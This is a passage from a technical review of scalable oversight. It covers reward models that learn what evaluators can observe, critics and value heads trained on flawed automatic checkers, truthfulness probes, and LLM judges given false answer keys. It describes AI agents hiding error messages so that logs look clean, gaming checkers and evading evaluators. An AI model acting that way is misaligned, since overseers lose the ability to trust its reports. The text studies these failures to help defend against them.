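Here G is the true value of a course of events. If the same events always produce the same observation, a standard reward model trained on unlimited comparisons learns G_obs, up to a constant. It becomes an evaluation simulator even though its input contains the truth.

In one of their examples, an AI assistant installs a graphics driver and may then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics chips. The evaluator reads only the log, and the assistant can add a short command that hides error messages. If the log mentions only the driver, the assistant may have stopped there, or it may have failed to install CUDA and hidden the error. The table uses their payoffs, with an extra penalty of 5 for a hidden failure and an evaluator who thinks there is a 20% chance that such a log hides one.

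| What happened | True value | Value the evaluator infers |
|---|---|---|
| Driver and CUDA installed | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA failed, error visible | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | −9 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−9) = −1 |
| CUDA not attempted | 1 | −1 |

Suppose the CUDA installation works half the time. Trying it with errors visible is worth 3.5 on average, and the evaluator values it correctly. Trying it with errors hidden is worth only 1, but the evaluator values it at 5, so training favours hiding them. If r is the extra penalty for a hidden failure, training favours hiding errors whenever the evaluator's suspicion is below 5/(5 + r), which is 50% here.

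A very suspicious evaluator causes a different problem. Suppose the installation works only 20% of the time, so the best choice is to leave CUDA alone, which is worth 1. An evaluator who thinks there is an 80% chance of a hidden failure values the log from that choice at −7. Training then favours attempting the installation with errors visible, which is worth −1 on average but proves that the assistant isn't hiding anything.

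Lang and colleagues call the first problem deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. They prove that at least one of the two must occur when no behaviour both is best and looks best. Compared with the best behaviour, the behaviour that training selects looks better but is worth less, so the gap between its apparent and true value is larger. This gap equals the evaluator's average overestimate minus the average underestimate, so the overestimate must be higher, the underestimate lower, or both.

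*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result as a bound on the gap, which must grow by at least as much as the true value falls. In the example with hidden errors, the gap grows by 4 and the true value falls by 2.5.

One possible remedy is to tell the learning algorithm what the evaluator believes. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulations where ordinary training had failed. The algorithm found the best behaviour in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. In practice, nobody can write down an evaluator's beliefs about every possible course of events.

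*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) suggests a simpler option for cases where the model is no better than the person at interpreting the observations. During training, the reward model would receive only what the person saw, so its input would match what the labels were based on. In theory, it could then generalise to the full record. It may therefore be reasonable to withhold evidence from a critic during training if the critic receives it later, but the QuALITY reward models didn't receive the passage at either stage.

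Li and colleagues instead train a second model, a monitor, to search the full record for deception. A separate language model, the verifier, checks the monitor's reports, and the agent loses reward when the verifier confirms one. On a simulated shopping task, this increased success without deception by 39.8% over the strongest alternative. Their guarantee of honest behaviour holds even if the verifier makes some mistakes, as long as the verifier's average score for any report is off by less than half the reward for a correct report. The verifier must therefore judge the evidence well, even when a false report sounds convincing.

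## Value heads and verifiers trained on checked outcomes

In mathematics and coding, a program can often supply the reward in place of a human judge or a learned reward model. It compares the final answer with a key or runs the code against tests. A critic trained on these results seems far more likely to track correctness than one trained on the opinions of hurried readers. Whether it does depends on how well it learns to predict the results and on what the program checks.

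### The target comes from the reward

A value head usually trains on the squared difference between its prediction v for an unfinished answer s and the reward R that the finished answer earns. The average loss splits into two parts, a step that Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Privy to the Foil*, use in a proof:

E[(R − v)² | s] = Var(R | s) + (E[R | s] − v)².

The first part measures how unpredictable the reward is and doesn't depend on v. The second is zero only when v = E[R | s], so the best prediction is the average reward, whatever the reward measures. If 70 of 100 continuations of a game end in a win, the loss is 0.21 at v = 0.7, 0.25 at v = 0.5 and 0.30 at v = 1.

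AlphaGo, the 2016 Go program, had a value network that predicted game results. The rules of Go determine who won, so the results used for training contained no wrong verdicts. If a network is trained with the same loss on a reward model's scores instead, it learns to predict those scores. Suppose a half-written answer has a 60% chance of ending as a confident wrong answer, which the reward model scores 3, and a 40% chance of ending as a hesitant correct one, which it scores 1. The best prediction is 2.2. If the next sentence makes the correct ending certain, the prediction drops to 1. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, would then make that sentence less likely because the prediction dropped.

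The target also depends on which model will finish the answer. A flawless first half has a low value if the model usually gets the second half wrong. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 to estimate how often a smaller model would succeed from various partial solutions. Although GPT-5 is good at maths, its mean squared error was 0.129 even with some information about the smaller model, compared with 0.051 for an 8-billion-parameter critic trained on that model's outcomes.

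### Predicting whether a model knows the answer

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained a value head to predict from a question whether the model would answer it correctly. They called the prediction P(IK), for "I know". The model answered each trivia question 30 times. If 20 answers matched the key, the training set included 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know", so the target was two thirds. They used log loss, which, like squared error, is minimized by predicting the average outcome.

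Given two new trivia questions, one that the largest model usually got right and one it usually got wrong, the model's head ranked the first higher 86% of the time. Without further training, the figure was 93% for arithmetic, 69% for Python functions and 62% for school maths problems, though the probabilities themselves were often too low. The head's estimates also changed appropriately with new information. When a relevant Wikipedia article was added to a question about which state founded a rodeo hall of fame in 2013, the estimated probability of a correct answer rose from 18% to 78%.

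A head could do well on trivia just by recognising hard questions. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues examined the questions that only one of two models, trained on different pre-training data, answered correctly. Each head gave a higher average score to the questions its own model got right than to those the other model got right, but only by about 6 percentage points. The heads had learned something about their own models, though apparently much less than about difficulty in general.

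The head's training target also differs from knowledge, because a model can be right by chance. Asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100, a model that picks numbers at random will be right about three times in four. On the trivia questions, a program graded answers by comparing strings of text, so it marked a correct answer wrong if the key didn't include that wording. If the key repeated a popular misconception, the head would learn to predict success whenever the model repeated it too. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't separate "the truth" from "what humans say". They didn't test the head on questions with wrong keys, so its good results don't show which of the two it predicts.

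### Ranking half-finished solutions

During reinforcement learning, a critic has to judge individual steps, which is harder than judging whole questions. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) measured how well PPO's value network did this for a 7-billion-parameter maths model. They estimated the true value of each step by having the model finish the solution 256 times from that point. Then they sampled five next steps and checked whether the network gave its highest score to the best one. For most of training, it did so at about the chance rate of 20%.

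Yet explained variance, the standard measure of a critic's quality, was high, between 0.7 and 0.9 across their tasks. It is the share of the variation in rewards that the critic's predictions account for, and a critic can score well on it without reading the solutions. Suppose the model solves half the problems 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. A critic that recognises only which half a problem belongs to gives the same score to every step in a solution, but its explained variance is 1 − 0.09/0.25 = 0.64.

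Standard critics still had this weakness two years later. In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a PPO critic's score moved in the right direction between points in a solution. It did so 50.3% of the time early in training and 45.9% at the end. In one solution, a false claim that x = 0 was the only answer cut the estimated chance of success by 99 percentage points, while the critic's score rose by 4. Some of these failures could be noise in the estimates, since many steps barely change the chance of success. But in a separate comparison, counting only changes that stood out from the noise raised a standard critic's accuracy only slightly, from 50.7% to 51.1%. The paper's own design, which adds up a contribution from every token, reached 53.9% on those changes, a small improvement.

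*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a critic with a similar fault. Its value rose when the text verified a conclusion or adopted a promising approach, but didn't fall at the error that later led to a contradiction. The paper attributes this to training the critic on final success rather than the correctness of the current step. That is only part of the explanation, because an error that ruins a solution also lowers the chance of final success, so an accurate value would have fallen there. The critic may have relied on phrases that tend to appear in successful solutions.

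Shan and colleagues suspect that one pass through a network allows too little computation to work out a value. Standard critics had almost the same error at every size from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. Critics that reasoned in writing before giving a score did better at every size and improved as they grew. The table shows how often each kind of critic gave its highest score to the best candidate step.

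| Candidates | Chance | Standard critic | Critic that reasons in writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

Liang and colleagues think that critics lack information. Their critic also reads other attempts at the same problem, normally one that the checker passed and one that it failed. Near the end of a solution, it scored successful attempts above failed ones 94% of the time, compared with 78% for a standard critic. Removing the pass and fail labels from the attempts erased most of the resulting improvement in the model's maths. The two explanations are compatible. However, a passed attempt contains an accepted answer, so the critic may have reached 94% by matching answers instead of checking the reasoning. If the checker wrongly failed a correct attempt, the critic also receives that mistake as evidence.

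### Correct answers that a program rejects

All these critics learn to predict a checker's verdict, so the checker's errors become part of their target. Gupta and Joshi collect measurements of checker accuracy, including some by Huang and colleagues in *From accuracy to robustness*. In that study, rule-based maths checkers had a precision of at least 0.99, meaning at least 99% of the answers they accepted were correct. Their average recall, the share of correct answers they accepted, was only 0.86 to 0.93, and it fell to between 0.35 and 0.58 on general science questions.

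Their survey also cites *TinyV*, in which Xu and colleagues audited 226,000 responses that a checker had rejected and found that 38.5% were correct. Most of these had been rejected over differences in language, formatting or notation. The figure looks much worse than the others, but it is a share of rejections, not of correct answers. Suppose 800 of 1,000 answers are correct and a checker with a recall of 0.86 accepts no wrong ones. It rejects 112 correct answers and 200 incorrect ones, so 36% of its rejections are mistakes. That share rises as the model improves, even if the checker stays the same.

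The audit in Gupta and Joshi's survey that traced most of one checker's failures to whitespace and punctuation also compared four configurations of widely used maths checkers. The four accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically equivalent to the key. One checker also accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct number was 10,000 or more. If a checker always rejects "1/2" when the key has "0.5", a value head trained well on its verdicts should lower its score as soon as the solution reaches "1/2", even though the answer is right.

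A checker's low recall alone doesn't make a critic prefer wrong answers. Even if only 35% of correct science answers pass, a critic can still rank them above incorrect answers, as long as incorrect answers pass less often. The ranking can fail when the pass rate depends on format. If correct fractions pass 5% of the time and near-miss decimals pass 10% of the time, a critic that accurately predicts the checker's verdict will rank the wrong decimal above the correct fraction.

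Tests for computer programs tend to make the opposite error, accepting wrong programs, because they can't cover every input. In one study in the survey, the original tests for a set of Python problems accepted 15.3% of the samples that a larger set of tests rejected, though on inspection only about half of those samples were wrong. This flaw raised the training reward without changing accuracy on new problems.

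How much an error matters for training depends on whether the model can exploit it. In the keyword experiment by Egashira and colleagues, a model trained with a checker that passed anything containing "python" solved 0.6% of problems, compared with 85.6% under a clean checker. False rejections did far less damage in *TinyV*, where repairing them raised accuracy from 51.8% to 54.5%. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves, for a simplified kind of model, that wrong rewards have little effect if they fall on outputs the model almost never produces. An undeserved low reward can even help by stopping the model from settling on a mediocre answer. These results concern what the model learns to do, and a critic trained on the same verdicts would still have the wrong target.

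### Right answers reached by wrong reasoning

A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. A grader who checks only the answer will accept the solution. That is right if the developer cares only about the answer, but it is a false acceptance if the developer wants valid reasoning. Shang and colleagues point out that maths rewards usually don't check the intermediate steps.

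Developers can label only the final result (outcome supervision) or each step (process supervision). Uesato and colleagues (2022) compared the two in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* and found that reward models trained on outcomes came to approximate feedback on the steps. They think this happens because a faulty step in maths usually leads to a wrong answer, and they expect a weaker effect in other fields.

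The effect should also depend on how easily flawed reasoning can reach the right answer. Suppose half of all solutions are sound and always reach the right answer, while the other half are flawed and guess among four options. Of the solutions with the right answer, 20% are flawed. A critic that can check the steps but can't solve the problem would do best to score sound solutions 1 and flawed ones 0.25. A critic that already knows the answer would do best to give a score of 1 to every solution that reaches it, without looking at the steps. A stronger critic may therefore be less useful for finding bad reasoning if its labels come only from final answers.

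*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) compared the two kinds of supervision more directly. It used a large reward model, trained on step labels, to label solutions for training smaller ones. One group of small models learned from the large model's label for each step, another from its label for each whole solution, and a third from a check of the final answer. Each small model then picked the best of 500 solutions. The group trained on step labels did best at every amount of data. The group trained on whole-solution labels clearly beat the one trained on final-answer checks, even though the large model was fallible. The paper identifies correct answers reached through faulty reasoning as the main weakness of final-answer checks, but adds that its dataset may exaggerate the problem.

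Step labels contain errors too. According to Gupta and Joshi, about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, the public set of human step labels from that project, are wrong. They also report that rephrasing a model's responses removed 43% of the reward it had gained from training against a step-level reward model. Much of what the model had learned was apparently a writing style that the reward model scored highly.

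### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows how often an evaluator errs, a simple formula can adjust the reward. As before, h is the evaluator's verdict and t the ground truth. Let a be the chance that the evaluator approves incorrect work, and b the chance that it rejects correct work. If the errors are otherwise random, the average verdict is

E[h | t] = a + (1 − a − b) t.

Solving for t gives the noise-corrected reward:

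r = (h − a) / (1 − a − b).

On average, r is 1 for correct work and 0 for incorrect work. The formula requires a + b < 1, meaning the evaluator must approve correct work more often than incorrect work.

Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, applied this to agents that operate a desktop computer. Their evaluator is a vision-language model that uses the instruction and a screenshot of the final screen to decide whether the agent has completed the task. They estimated a and b for each operating system on tasks they had set aside and labelled with the true outcome. On Linux, the evaluator approved about 25% of failures and rejected about 52% of successes. An approval is therefore worth (1 − 0.25)/0.23, or about 3.3, and a rejection about −1.1.

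They trained a separate agent for each operating system and measured its success on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Before training | Trained on raw verdicts | Trained on corrected rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| macOSWorld | 8.4% | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Windows Agent Arena | 33.1% | 35.7% | 44.2% |
| OSWorld (Linux) | 28.3% | 41.8% | 43.2% |

The correction added 5.1 percentage points on average, but only 1.6 points when all three systems used the same agent. The paper's results show a large gain from raw verdicts on OSWorld, although its conclusion describes them as slightly harmful there.

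It is unclear why the correction should help these agents. With fixed error rates, it only shifts and rescales the reward, so the behaviour approved most often still earns the most. Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge that rescaling makes no difference in expectation to this type of training. The extra success may come from how PPO handles larger rewards, or partly from chance.

The correction changes a value head's output from a probability of approval to a probability of being correct. A perfect head would give certain success 0.48 and certain failure 0.25 if trained on the raw Linux verdicts, but 1 and 0 if trained on the corrected rewards. This works only if the errors are random, and it doesn't change the order of the scores.

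Suppose the evaluator's mistaken approvals on Linux all have the same cause. The agent saves a report in the wrong folder, but the final screen looks the same as if it had used the right one. These cases make up a quarter of all failures, and the evaluator approves every one. After the correction, each receives a reward of 3.3 and every other failure receives −1.1, so failures still average 0, as the formula is meant to ensure. Genuine successes average 1, because the evaluator rejects about half of them. Training therefore rewards a misplaced report more than a real success, as it would with the raw verdicts. As the agent misplaces more reports, the evaluator's rate of mistaken approvals also rises above the 25% measured beforehand. Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge that error rates may shift in this way during training.

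Experiments in Gupta and Joshi's survey partly support this. When the wrong labels came from the model's own typical mistakes, one correction failed even with the true error rates. But the same kind of correction raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when a checker wrongly rejected certain formats. In that case, a second, small model re-examined about a tenth of the rejections, which gave the method information beyond the checker's output.

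Sumyk and Kosovan suggest estimating separate error rates for each family of tasks or each application. This would help where the evaluator is merely less reliable than usual. But if the evaluator approves every attempt to save a report, a = 1 and b = 0, and the formula divides by zero. The evaluator's verdicts on those tasks contain no information about success, so the developer has to check the folder for the report.

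## Truthfulness probes and statements that are false but believed

A model may internally represent a failure in its work that an evaluator's verdicts don't reveal, as the predictor in the SmartVault had to represent the theft. Researchers use truthfulness probes to look for such information in a model's activations. But a probe also learns from labels, and it may measure what people believe, or what the speaker in a text would say.

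### Fitting a direction to plain facts

To train a linear probe, researchers run statements with known truth values, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan", through the language model and record the activations h at one layer. In Llama 3.3 70B, h is a list of 8,192 numbers. Logistic regression then finds weights w and a constant b that bring

c = σ(w · h + b)

close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and a statement's score depends only on how far along that direction its activations lie. A simpler method uses the difference between the average activations of the true and false statements as w. Neither method changes the language model.

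The usual measure of a probe's success is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect ranking gives 1, random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfectly reversed ranking gives 0.

Probes often score above 0.95 on plain facts, but these scores are weak evidence of which property the probes measure. "Paris is in France" is true, nearly everyone believes it, people write it far more often than "Paris is in Japan", and almost any speaker would say it. "Paris is in Japan" has none of these properties. A probe that measures any one of them, or a mixture, will rank the two sentences correctly, and adding more facts about cities won't distinguish the four properties.

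Negated statements help show whether a probe measures truth or only word association. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on affirmative statements were nearly perfect on statements of that kind from layer 4 onward. On negated statements, the same probes had an AUROC of about 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning they almost always ranked false statements such as "Paris is not in France" above true ones. These early-layer probes may have measured whether the two names are associated. Probes from the middle layers handled negation well. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* reports that probes trained on single statements also work on statements joined by "and" and, less well, by "or". A good probe therefore measures more than word association, though it could still be measuring belief rather than truth.

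Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, object to treating a probe's human-written labels as a record of what the model has learned. People can check a map and label "Bissau is in Congo" false, but a model trained on no text about Bissau has not learned whether the statement is true. A two-class probe must still classify it as true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad propose adding a third class, "neither", and report that models represent such statements differently from both true and false ones. A third class would not help when labelers share a misconception, because their labels would train the probe to score it as true.

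### Alice, Bob and the quirky models

To test probes on models that give wrong answers, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on each of 12 datasets, making 96 "quirky" models with known faults (*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, 2023). Every prompt named a character, and the models learned to answer correctly when the name was Alice and to follow a fixed wrong rule when it was Bob. On addition problems, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he accepts 12 + 7 = 29 and rejects 12 + 7 = 19. On product reviews, he calls a review positive if it contains any word from a list of positive words.

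The researchers trained probes only on prompts with Alice, where the correct answer and the model's output are nearly always the same, so a probe could learn to predict either. They then tested the probes on prompts with Bob, where a probe that had learned to predict the output would reproduce Bob's mistakes.

The most successful method appended each of the two possible answers to the prompt, recorded the activations at both, and fitted a logistic regression to the combined list. The researchers chose the earliest layer that worked almost as well as the best one on Alice's prompts, so the choice used no information about Bob.

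The researchers measured success by the performance gap recovered, calculated from AUROCs against the correct labels. The floor, which replaces the weak supervisor in the formula, is a probe trained to predict Bob's answers in Bob's prompts. The ceiling is a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The floor averaged 0.53 and the ceiling 0.89. The best method recovered 89% of the gap, so its AUROC was about 0.85. In a harder test, the researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best method recovered 75% of the gap, with an AUROC of 0.79 against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

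The floor is as high as 0.53 because Bob's rules often give the right answer. Mallen and colleagues therefore also scored the probes on the disagreement set, the questions on which Alice and Bob differ. Probes from the middle layers still mostly matched Alice's answers there, while probes from later layers sometimes matched the model's output. On hard science questions, the best method recovered only 40% of the gap. On two datasets, about capitals and authors, the models barely learned Bob's errors, so the floor and ceiling were too close for the ratio to be informative.

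In the reverse experiment, probes trained on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts tended to keep predicting Bob's answers in Alice's prompts, even though the model was now answering correctly. The activations contained both the truth and Bob's rule whichever name appeared, and the training labels determined which one the probe learned. A developer with correct labels could therefore use a probe to recover the truth, but labels from somebody like Bob would train it to predict Bob's answers instead.

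### What installed errors leave untested

Fine-tuning taught each quirky model to give correct answers when the prompt named Alice and Bob's answers when it named Bob. A model trained on one group of mistaken annotators has no equivalent of Alice. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that a model might always use a mechanism that doesn't track the truth but gives wrong answers only on questions people can't check. A probe trained on the questions people can check might learn to read that mechanism. They suggest repeating the work with models trained on preference feedback, where nothing in the prompt marks the unreliable labels.

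Bob's errors also differ from the mistakes people make. Nobody believes that 12 + 7 = 29, so a probe that measures what people believe would pass this test as easily as one that measures truth.

False facts that a model learns without a cue like Bob's name can mislead a truth probe. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports experiments that implanted false facts in models, either by fine-tuning or through the prompt. Probes often scored statements that matched the false fact as true, especially in multiple-choice format and less so in ordinary chat. The results may differ from those for the quirky models because those models had to keep Bob's rule separate from a correct one, whereas an implanted fact replaced the correct one. An annotator's mistake that appears throughout a critic's training data seems more like an implanted fact.

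Unaltered models may rarely give a confidently wrong answer when a probe is confidently correct. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) compared probes with the direct answers of two older models. On science questions, a probe on GPT-J was right 88.6% of the time, and the model's own answers were right 84.1% of the time. Much of the probes' advantage came from better-calibrated confidence on uncertain questions. Confident contradictions between probe and answer were rare on two of the three datasets, and on the third the probes also made many errors.

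### False statements that Darwin believed

Historical beliefs are closer to the errors a real evaluator might make. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (June 2026), Sturgeon, Africa and Black had models play ten historical figures, including Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five general types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, they used a language model to write 120 false statements that the character would have believed and 120 on similar topics that the character would have rejected. One statement Darwin would have believed is "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves."

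All 240 statements are false today, so a probe that measures only truth should score the two groups alike. A probe that measures what the speaker would say should score the believed statements much higher when the model plays Darwin.

The researchers trained the probe on 1,600 plain statements. Before any role-play, it gave the two groups almost the same scores. The researchers then put the models in character in four ways: a system prompt, 32 biographical questions and answers in the prompt, fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers, and a longer "character training" procedure based on a written description of the character's voice and worldview.

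When a model took on a character, the scores of false statements tended to fall, but they fell less for statements the character believed. The protection gap is the change in score for believed falsehoods minus the change for rejected ones. If scores fall by 1 for believed falsehoods and by 1.9 for rejected ones, the gap is 0.9. On Llama 3.3 70B, the gap was 0.86 with a system prompt, 0.46 with biographical questions, 0.93 after fine-tuning and 0.56 after character training. It was positive for 14 of the 15 characters after character training and for all 15 with the other three methods.

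So the speaker's beliefs appear to affect the score. But these gaps are in the probe's raw units, so they don't show whether believed falsehoods came to score like true statements. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore used a second scale, on which 0 is the average score of false statements and 1 the average score of true ones. Fine-tuning on a character raised the score of believed falsehoods by only 0.05 on Llama, to 0.43, and by 0.04 on the smaller Qwen 3 8B, to 0.36. True statements that the character would also have accepted scored 0.86. With a probe retrained on the fine-tuned Llama model, the protection gap on this second scale was −0.03, so the large gap of 0.93 depends on how one measures it.

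The fine-tuned models didn't act as though they held the beliefs either. The researchers had each model assert a false statement and then challenged it. Separately, they asked questions whose answers depended on the statement. The table gives results for Llama.

| Training | Rise towards "true" | Defended the statement | Reasoned from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
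| Character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Emergent misalignment occurs when training on narrow harmful material, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general. The last row uses different falsehoods, and its rise of 0.28 is for those that deny or praise historical atrocities. Shallow role-play hardly changed what the probe measured, but deeper training changed both that and the model's behaviour. A probe on a heavily trained model may therefore reflect what the training instilled, whether or not it is true.

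The control experiments are less clear than the main text suggests. According to the main text, neutral facts don't reproduce the protection gap. But in the appendix, biographical facts about the right character gave a gap of 0.88 on Llama, facts about other characters gave 0.67, and encyclopedia facts gave about 0.35. Much of the gap on Llama could therefore come from features of the prompt other than the character. On Qwen, only facts about the right character gave a positive gap. The Llama figures also appear to come from a middle layer where, by the paper's own check, the probe does no better than chance on chat-formatted text.

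### Nearly at right angles

Sturgeon and colleagues also trained a separate probe to distinguish the believed falsehoods from the rejected ones. It was 95.2% accurate, so the activations contain plenty of information about what a character would endorse. The endorsement direction was nearly perpendicular to the truth direction (cosine similarity −0.003), about as unrelated as two random directions would be. This is evidence that the model represents truth and endorsement separately.

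The angle alone is weaker evidence than it sounds, because activations vary a lot along a few directions and hardly at all along most others. For example, two probes with weights (1, 10) and (1, −0.1) are at right angles, since their dot product is 1 × 1 + 10 × (−0.1) = 0. But if the two activations vary independently, the first with a standard deviation of 10 and the second with one of 0.1, both probes' scores depend almost entirely on the first activation, and their correlation is 0.995.

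In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary cosine similarity explained 56% of the variation in how well a probe trained on one kind of statement worked on another. A version that weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it explained 98%. The role-play study reports only ordinary cosine similarity for endorsement. It has better evidence that doesn't depend on either similarity measure: before role-play, the truth probe gave believed and rejected falsehoods nearly the same scores.

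Historical errors are also fairly easy cases. Modern writing mostly describes the aether as a discarded theory, so a probe that measures what people believe today would reject it too.

### A correct answer in the wrong brackets

The role-play study placed its statements in the user's message, though the researchers report similar results when they moved them to the model's turn. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tests on models' own words, using 8,916 answers from three models. Half were wrong answers that the models gave as personas such as a flat-earther and an astronomer who follows Ptolemy. The other half were the correct answers that the same models gave as ordinary assistants.

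If each answer keeps its original prompt, a probe can succeed just by recognising the persona. The researchers therefore also placed both answers after the persona's prompt. They added three tests in which the wrong answer has a property that usually goes with truth:

- **Likelihood:** earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, which makes another wrong answer more likely.
- **Persona belief:** the prompt describes a character who privately believes a wrong answer but may not say so.
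- **Compliance:** the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the choice is between "(13)" and "[11]".

The table shows the AUROC of several probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe learned from | Original prompts | Same persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain facts in chat format | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
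| The follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Pairs of truthful and dishonest replies | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Plain facts plus forced wrong answers | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On the compliance test, the probe trained on plain facts scored the wrong answer higher about nine times in ten, because that answer was in the requested brackets. All but one of the older probes did worse than chance on this test, and the remaining one tended to rank wrong answers above right ones on some of the other tests. Models learn to be both truthful and obedient, so a probe trained on ordinary data can easily confuse truthfulness with obedience.

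The researchers built the probe in the last row themselves. They added training questions whose prompts demanded the wrong answer, so that the obedient answer was likely but false. This effectively put a disagreement set into the training data. The probe's perfect score on the three extra tests is unsurprising, since its training directly targeted two of the properties they test. Its 0.98 on personas absent from the training data is more impressive, and it stayed at 0.90 or above on all three models.

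There are probably other confounders. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three extra tests but scored 0.17 when both answers followed the persona's prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues also dropped every question that the ordinary assistant got wrong, so truth and the assistant's belief coincide throughout their data. A probe that measured only the assistant's belief would have scored the same.

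### Irrelevant sentences and unusual wording

A probe's score for a statement should sometimes depend on the text before it. For example, "The children are wet" becomes more plausible after "Four children are playing in some water." In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) measured this dependence by running Llama 2 7B on answers to school science questions, with and without relevant premises. A logistic-regression probe scored the answers 0.50 on average without premises, 0.78 after supporting premises and 0.24 after contradicting ones.

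But unrelated premises and strings of random characters also moved individual scores, typically about as much as a relevant premise did. For probes trained on more realistic examples that included premises, irrelevant text still moved scores a little over half as much as a relevant premise did.

Schouten and colleagues also shifted the model's representation of a premise along the probe's direction, which changed the scores of the statements that followed by up to about ten percentage points. The direction seems, then, to play some part in the model's inferences. In the later layers of one instruction-tuned model, the scores depended more on the claims in earlier sentences, even where the model's own assessment differed. A false claim early in a persuasive answer could therefore raise the probe's scores for later claims that rest on it.

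Rewording can make true and false statements harder to separate, even without extra sentences. Haller and colleagues found this drop even with newly trained probes, so the loss was in the model's representations, and a better training set for the probe wouldn't fully repair it. Statements about questions that the model answered correctly lost separability about as fast as the rest. Translation reduced separability more than the text's likelihood would predict. Negation barely reduced it, which suggests that earlier failures on negated statements came from the probes and not from what the model represents.

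### One direction or several

Results from Ying and colleagues may explain why truthfulness probes succeed in some cases and fail in others. They trained probes on five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. But the same probes were close to chance, at about 0.55, on cases where a model abandoned its original answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. An evaluator would approve this kind of wrong answer. A probe trained on all the datasets did well on each, so a direction that works broadly can exist even when training on plain facts fails to find it.

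It isn't clear that this broader direction represents truth. In one dataset, the model is prompted to pretend to be dishonest, and the labels count true statements as lies because they defy the user's expectations. A probe that fits those labels along with the rest must depend partly on expectations. In a separate experiment on a smaller model, adding a general direction to the activations slightly weakened the model's preference for correct answers, while most of the narrower directions strengthened it. The general direction may be useful for monitoring a model even if the model doesn't use it to choose its answers.

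There is fairly strong evidence that models represent something about truth that is distinct from what they are about to output and from what a character they are playing would say. There is much weaker evidence that a probe trained on plain facts will detect this representation and continue to detect it in new contexts. Probes have been tested least on misconceptions that are still common and that the model may share. Haller and colleagues included TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to invite such misconceptions, and their probes for Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of at least 0.75 on the original wording. But those probes were trained on correctly labelled examples from the same set, which a developer who shares the misconceptions could not have supplied.

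## LLM judges given a false answer key

A developer's misconceptions can affect a truthfulness probe only through its training labels, but they can affect an LLM judge more directly, because the judge's prompt often includes a reference answer to grade against. A good reference can improve the judge's grading. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) found that judges struggle on questions they can't answer themselves, and that a small judge with high-quality references agreed with human annotators more than GPT-4o did with machine-written references.

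But a reference can be wrong. An experimenter can test whether a judge checks the work or defers to the reference by changing the reference while keeping the question and answer the same. If the judge stops giving a correct answer credit when the reference changes, it was deferring.

### Physics answers marked three ways

In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five models mark answers to 1,151 physics questions from British school exams and university textbooks. GPT-3.5 had written one answer to each question, and 57% of the answers received full marks from at least two of three human markers. The models marked every answer under three conditions: with no solution, with the official solution, and with a false one. DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the five judges, made each false solution by changing the official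 answer in one of five ways, such as moving it by a factor of ten, flipping its sign or choosing a different multiple-choice option.

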